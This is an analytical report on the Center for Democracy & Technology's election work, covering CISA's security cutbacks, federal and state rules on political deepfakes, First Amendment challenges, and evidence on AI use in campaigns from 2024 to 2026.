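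Jackson and colleagues conclude that AI mostly worsens existing problems and that officials can adapt the plans they already have. The federal Election Assistance Commission gave similarly basic advice in its August 2023 AI toolkit: explain the rules clearly, reach voters through the media they use, and train poll workers in customer service. CDT's agreement with these two groups is reassuring, but it reflects the opinions of experienced people. The exercises did not measure whether any of these responses would persuade a doubtful voter.

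### CDT's work after the CISA cuts

CDT's advice on cybersecurity assumed that local offices could get outside help. Much of that help came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA funded the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which election offices shared warnings about threats. In March 2025 CISA confirmed that it had ended this funding and paused all its election security work during an internal review, according to a letter to the agency from Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle (Padilla and Morelle, 2025).

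CISA disputes how much officials lost. A spokesperson told Spotlight PA (2025) that the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that ran the center, had chosen to close it and could have paid for it with other money. CISA also told Morelle that election offices would still get threat information, security assessments and help recovering from attacks, as other critical infrastructure does. Congress later told CISA to continue the center. According to a September 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2026), CISA had released none of the more than $39.6 million set aside for the center.

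In a 2026 survey of local election officials, the Brennan Center (2026) found that 46% wanted government guidance on using AI in their work, up from 31% in 2024. The share who used AI had risen from 5% to 16%.

In response to the cuts, CDT pressed CISA to explain its decisions and worked with other election experts to find the gaps. A CDT interviewee told StateScoop that CDT wanted to get security information to officials through the right partners, whether or not its name was on the result. The interviewee also said the pullback had weakened trust and left officials less sure whom to contact. Nonprofits can pass on warnings but lack a federal agency's access to intelligence.

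In November 2025 CDT also announced a "research sprint" to check how accessible election websites are to disabled people, so that officials could fix problems before the midterms. CDT presented this as helping to fill the gap left by CISA, which is a stretch, because an accessible website does not protect an office from hackers. The review makes more sense as a follow-up to CDT's chatbot work, because sending a blind voter from a chatbot to an official website helps only if the voter's screen-reading software can handle the site.

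Election offices have other reasons to fix their sites. A federal rule requires accessible web pages, forms and election results by April 26, 2027, or by April 2028 in places with fewer than 50,000 people, according to the Center for Civic Design, a nonprofit that works on voting materials. In January 2026, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC, 2026) advised offices to train all staff in web accessibility basics and write a testing plan. CDT does not appear to have published the results of its own review, so it is unclear how many sites it checked or whether any office made changes before the midterms.

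## Positions on deepfake rules and the study of campaigns

In a 2024 brief, Harper asked AI companies to refuse to make certain fakes. Legislators can also ban the distribution of deceptive deepfakes of candidates, or pass a disclosure rule, which allows such deepfakes if they are labeled. Company policies can be as strict as a ban, but companies adopt them voluntarily and can drop them at any time.

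### The Senate bills

On May 15, 2024, the Senate Rules Committee advanced three bills on AI and elections, all sponsored by its chair, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The table draws on a news report posted by Klobuchar's office, a summary by the law firm Mintz (2024) and an article by the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that supports the ban and the disclosure rule.

| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote |
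| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI-made audio, images and video of federal candidates | 9–2 |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Require a disclaimer on political ads that AI created or materially changed, with fines for leaving it out | 9–2 |
| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Have two federal agencies write voluntary guidance for election offices | 11–0 |

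Klobuchar made the case for the ban in a later speech, printed in the Congressional Record. She expected only about half the states to pass their own laws, and argued that the country could not rely on that patchwork and on companies' promises. The ban would exempt parody and satire. It has a clear advantage over labeling fakes, because a voter may remember a convincing fake long after forgetting the label.

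None of the bills became law. In October 2026 there was still no federal law specifically on AI-made political ads, as Solender reported in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026).

### Satire and the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects political speech, including much that is false, more strongly than almost any other kind. A law that restricts such speech because of its content usually has to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. In testimony to the Senate Rules Committee, Cohn argued that laws against deceptive election speech will fail this test. Cohn asked whether such a law is necessary, whether it covers too much, and whether something milder would work.

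A ban on deepfakes can cover too much, including satire. In 2026 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Republican candidate for the Senate, released an ad in which a lifelike AI version of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, rewrites the Book of Genesis to make God nonbinary and draws in a Bible with crayons. Dale Leal reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that the ad quotes real remarks by Talarico but puts them in an absurd scene. Paxton could call that satire, while Talarico told NBC that such videos are "lying about a candidate". Even if a ban exempted satire, a judge would have to decide whether the ad qualified, and a cautious campaign might drop lawful satire to avoid a lawsuit.

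Federal judge John Mendez accepted the free speech argument in October 2024 and blocked a California ban, AB 2839. He wrote that the law "unconstitutionally stifles the free and unfettered exchange of ideas", according to the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes*.

Some opponents reject labels too. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, urged the committee not to advance any of the three bills, which its *Testimony* calls "a solution in search of a problem". The group's best argument, made in *AI, elections, and political speech*, is that deliberately telling people to vote on the wrong day is already illegal, whether the person doing it uses AI, a fax machine or paper stapled to a utility pole. The group also suspects the motives of people in power who warn about new kinds of political speech, and it points out that AI helps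 small campaigns reach more voters.

The argument about existing law works well for lies about when and how to vote, but less well for deepfakes of candidates. A candidate can sue for defamation, but the case is unlikely to end before the election.

### What CDT has said about the rules

CDT's position on the Senate bills is hard to establish. In August, CDT (2024) sent a newsletter listing a commentary called "Senate Rules Committee Advances Bills to Address Harmful AI in Elections", but neither the title nor the newsletter indicates whether CDT supported the ban, the disclosure rule or the guidance for election offices. CDT (2024) did not mention the bills in an earlier newsletter, sent eight days after the vote. It quoted Givens there as saying "It's time for Congress to act", but the comment was about a general Senate plan for AI.

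CDT also does not appear to have filed a comment on the FCC's July 2024 proposal that radio and television stations ask whether each political ad contained AI-generated content and, if so, announce it on air. ITIF's *Comments to the FCC on AI-Generated Content in Political Ads* (2024) objected that the proposal drew an arbitrary line between AI and other content, and Americans for Prosperity (2024) called it "deeply concerning". Neither of CDT's newsletters mentions a comment to the FCC or to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law.

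The newsletters don't mention a court brief on a deepfake law either. The May newsletter reports that CDT joined a brief arguing that Montana's TikTok ban would violate users' First Amendment rights. It also announces a symposium on AI and free speech that CDT was organizing with The Future of Free Speech. CDT takes speech objections seriously, but the brief doesn't show CDT's view of the Senate bill, because banning an app raises different questions from banning deepfakes.

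CDT has been much clearer about voluntary measures. Harper writes that it "has supported several initiatives to create voluntary standards" for technology companies. Harper doesn't name the best-known one there, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), and CDT does not appear to have issued a statement on it. The August newsletter also suggests that candidates pledge not to use AI-generated content. In February 2026 Linzer and Harper published a review of social media platforms' policies. Verified Voting (2026), an election security nonprofit, cites the review in an open letter.

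Harper commented most directly on legislation in Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), saying that laws on the use of AI are "a piece of the puzzle" but not the only solution, and that society also needs to become more resilient. This position is compatible with a disclosure rule or a narrow ban but doesn't endorse either.

CDT therefore differs from the bills' sponsors mainly in emphasis. Klobuchar wants a federal law because she thinks voluntary commitments are not enough, while CDT has put much of its effort into getting better commitments. CDT disagrees more deeply with Americans for Prosperity. It considers election deepfakes a real danger, and the company rules that Harper proposed would block more material than the Senate ban, including some satire.

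Company rules have a legal advantage, since the First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies. OpenAI may refuse to produce a fake video of a senator even if Congress could not forbid it. But companies have to be willing to act, and Harper told Route Fifty that their political incentives to do so "are not strong right now". The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed how well the accord's 27 signatories had kept their commitments and concluded that voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable rules.

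### What 20 interviews can show about campaigns

CDT's main evidence on how campaigns behaved in 2024 comes from *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025). Between October and December 2024, Jackson and Harper interviewed 20 people, including political consultants and sellers of political AI tools from both sides, and people in the technology industry. They conducted ten interviews before the November election and ten after it. Some interviewees stayed anonymous to speak freely.

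Campaigns experimented with AI in public. Three presidential candidates, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, and Shamaine Daniels, a candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic robocaller. But Jackson and Harper write that most misuse of AI in 2024 did not come from campaigns.

Harper told Route Fifty that campaign staff and consultants believed voters would punish a candidate who made deepfakes, and that this self-imposed norm was "the primary inhibitor" of harmful use. By late 2025, Harper said, the belief was breaking down. CDT's newsletter announcing the report emphasized companies' policies, which it said had helped prevent harmful uses. Both may have played a part, but stricter company rules would achieve little if fear of voters was the main restraint. The case of Kennedy's chatbot suggests that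 company rules were fairly weak, because the chatbot came back after OpenAI suspended it, once the campaign had switched to another model provider.

The interviews are good evidence that people in the business held this belief, but much weaker evidence that it caused the restraint. The interviewees were not a random sample, and someone who had made a nasty deepfake had good reason to turn down an interview. People also tend to give flattering accounts of their own motives, and respect for voters is a more flattering reason than having no time to learn the software. The ten people interviewed after the election already knew that no deepfake had decided it.

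Several other explanations fit the same facts. Jackson and Harper note that campaigns had very little time to adapt to the technology. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that mass persuasion is difficult and target audiences are hard to reach. If so, a campaign might skip deepfakes simply because they win few votes. Researchers would need to compare similar campaigns in states with and without deepfake laws to separate fear of voters from fear of the law.

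*Political Machines* (Martin, Jackson and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the University of Texas at Austin, offers some support for Harper's view that law was not the main restraint. Its researchers wrote in Lawfare that most of the candidates, strategists and vendors they interviewed claimed to follow "unwritten" guidelines, such as not spreading false content, and that interviewees from both parties saw little meaningful regulation. However, Jackson also co-wrote this study, and it has the same weakness of relying on what campaigns say about themselves.

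A March 2026 survey by the political consultants' trade association, AAPC (2026), had a larger sample of 213 consultants. Nearly six in ten used AI daily and more than eight in ten used it weekly. The question covers all uses of AI, so a consultant who drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one who makes deepfakes.

### Deepfakes in the 2025 and 2026 campaigns

Campaigns over the next two years provide a check on Harper's warning. In 2025 John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of Ghazala Hashmi, the Democratic candidate, who had declined to debate in person. In the New York City mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo posted a deepfake ad that attacked Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes, then deleted it. The deletion suggests that a backlash could still hurt a candidate. Reid and Cuomo both lost, but there is no evidence that the deepfakes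 were the reason.

Deepfakes were far more common in 2026. Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted a fake video in January that showed a primary opponent, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog". It had no AI disclosure, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Almost six months before the midterms, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads mocking Talarico, as PolitiFact reported. Solender lists many more from the general election, including these:

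| Race | Who made the ad | What the AI scenes show | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Georgia, Senate | Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned group | Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments | None, and Georgia law doesn't require one |
| Michigan, Senate | Front Line Action | Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a "Death to America" card | Written and spoken |
| Pennsylvania, governor | Stacy Garrity's campaign | Governor Josh Shapiro talking about taxes, abortion and data centers | The fake Shapiro says that AI made the ad |
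| Texas, Senate | Ken Paxton's campaign | Talarico defacing a Bible | A written notice, which Dale Leal says appears after 20 seconds |

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, has the best count of ads made or enhanced with AI. It had found 33 by May 2026, 164 by early September and 220 by October 11, with estimated spending of $137 million. Dale Leal puts total campaign ad spending at more than $10 billion, so the known AI ads made up less than 1.4% of it. The true share is higher because researchers can't always tell when an ad used AI.

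These ads support Harper's main point. Major candidates and well-funded groups used deepfakes openly, which they probably would not have done if they had expected voters to punish them severely. But the count does not measure how much has changed since 2024, because it includes ads with AI scenes that fool nobody, and some of the growth came from the election getting closer. Cheaper and better tools could also explain part of the rise, even if campaigns' beliefs about voters have not changed.

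Harper also told Route Fifty that the norms were eroding "in a bipartisan way". The evidence for this is mixed. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* mentions an AI ad by Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat running for Congress in Illinois. But the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) covers the 164 ads found by September, of which 80% came from Republican candidates or groups that support them and 11% from the Democratic side.

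In the same count, 69% of the ads had no AI disclaimer. The real figure is probably higher, since the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers.

### State laws and the courts

When the Senate committee voted in May 2024, 14 states had deepfake laws. By August 2026, 29 states had such laws in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), which used figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, Maryland bans them all year, and the other 26 require disclosure. Solender's October total of 31 states seems to include California and Hawaii, where courts have permanently blocked the laws on First Amendment grounds.

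California and Hawaii are both trying other approaches. A California law that partly took effect on August 3, 2026, requires disclosure of AI-generated images in general. Hawaii passed a law in July against running deepfake ads without the subject's consent. A separate California law, AB 2355, requires political committees to put a disclaimer on AI-generated ads, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

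Minnesota's ban is stricter than a disclosure rule because it covers even labeled deepfakes, if someone distributes them without the candidate's consent and with intent to injure the candidate or influence the election. The R Street Institute reported a First Amendment challenge to the ban in 2025. Axios still listed it as in effect in August 2026, but the California and Hawaii rulings suggest that it is vulnerable.

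Bans also fail to cover many deepfakes. The Texas ban, for example, did not apply to the Citizens for Sanity ads about Talarico because they appeared months before the election. In the NOTUS article *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren't Prepared*, Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants complained that the differing state laws discourage legitimate uses of AI while malicious users keep experimenting.

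Disclosure rules are more likely to survive a court challenge, but they may not change much. Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont legislators in a presentation for NCSL that research isn't clear on whether labels work, that their effects are small, and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. The risk of being hurt by a label gives honest campaigns a reason to avoid deepfakes, but it also gives dishonest ones a reason to omit the label. That risk depends on voters disliking what the label discloses. If Harper is right that campaigns no longer expect voters to punish deepfakes, a rule that only requires a label will deter fewer deepfakes.
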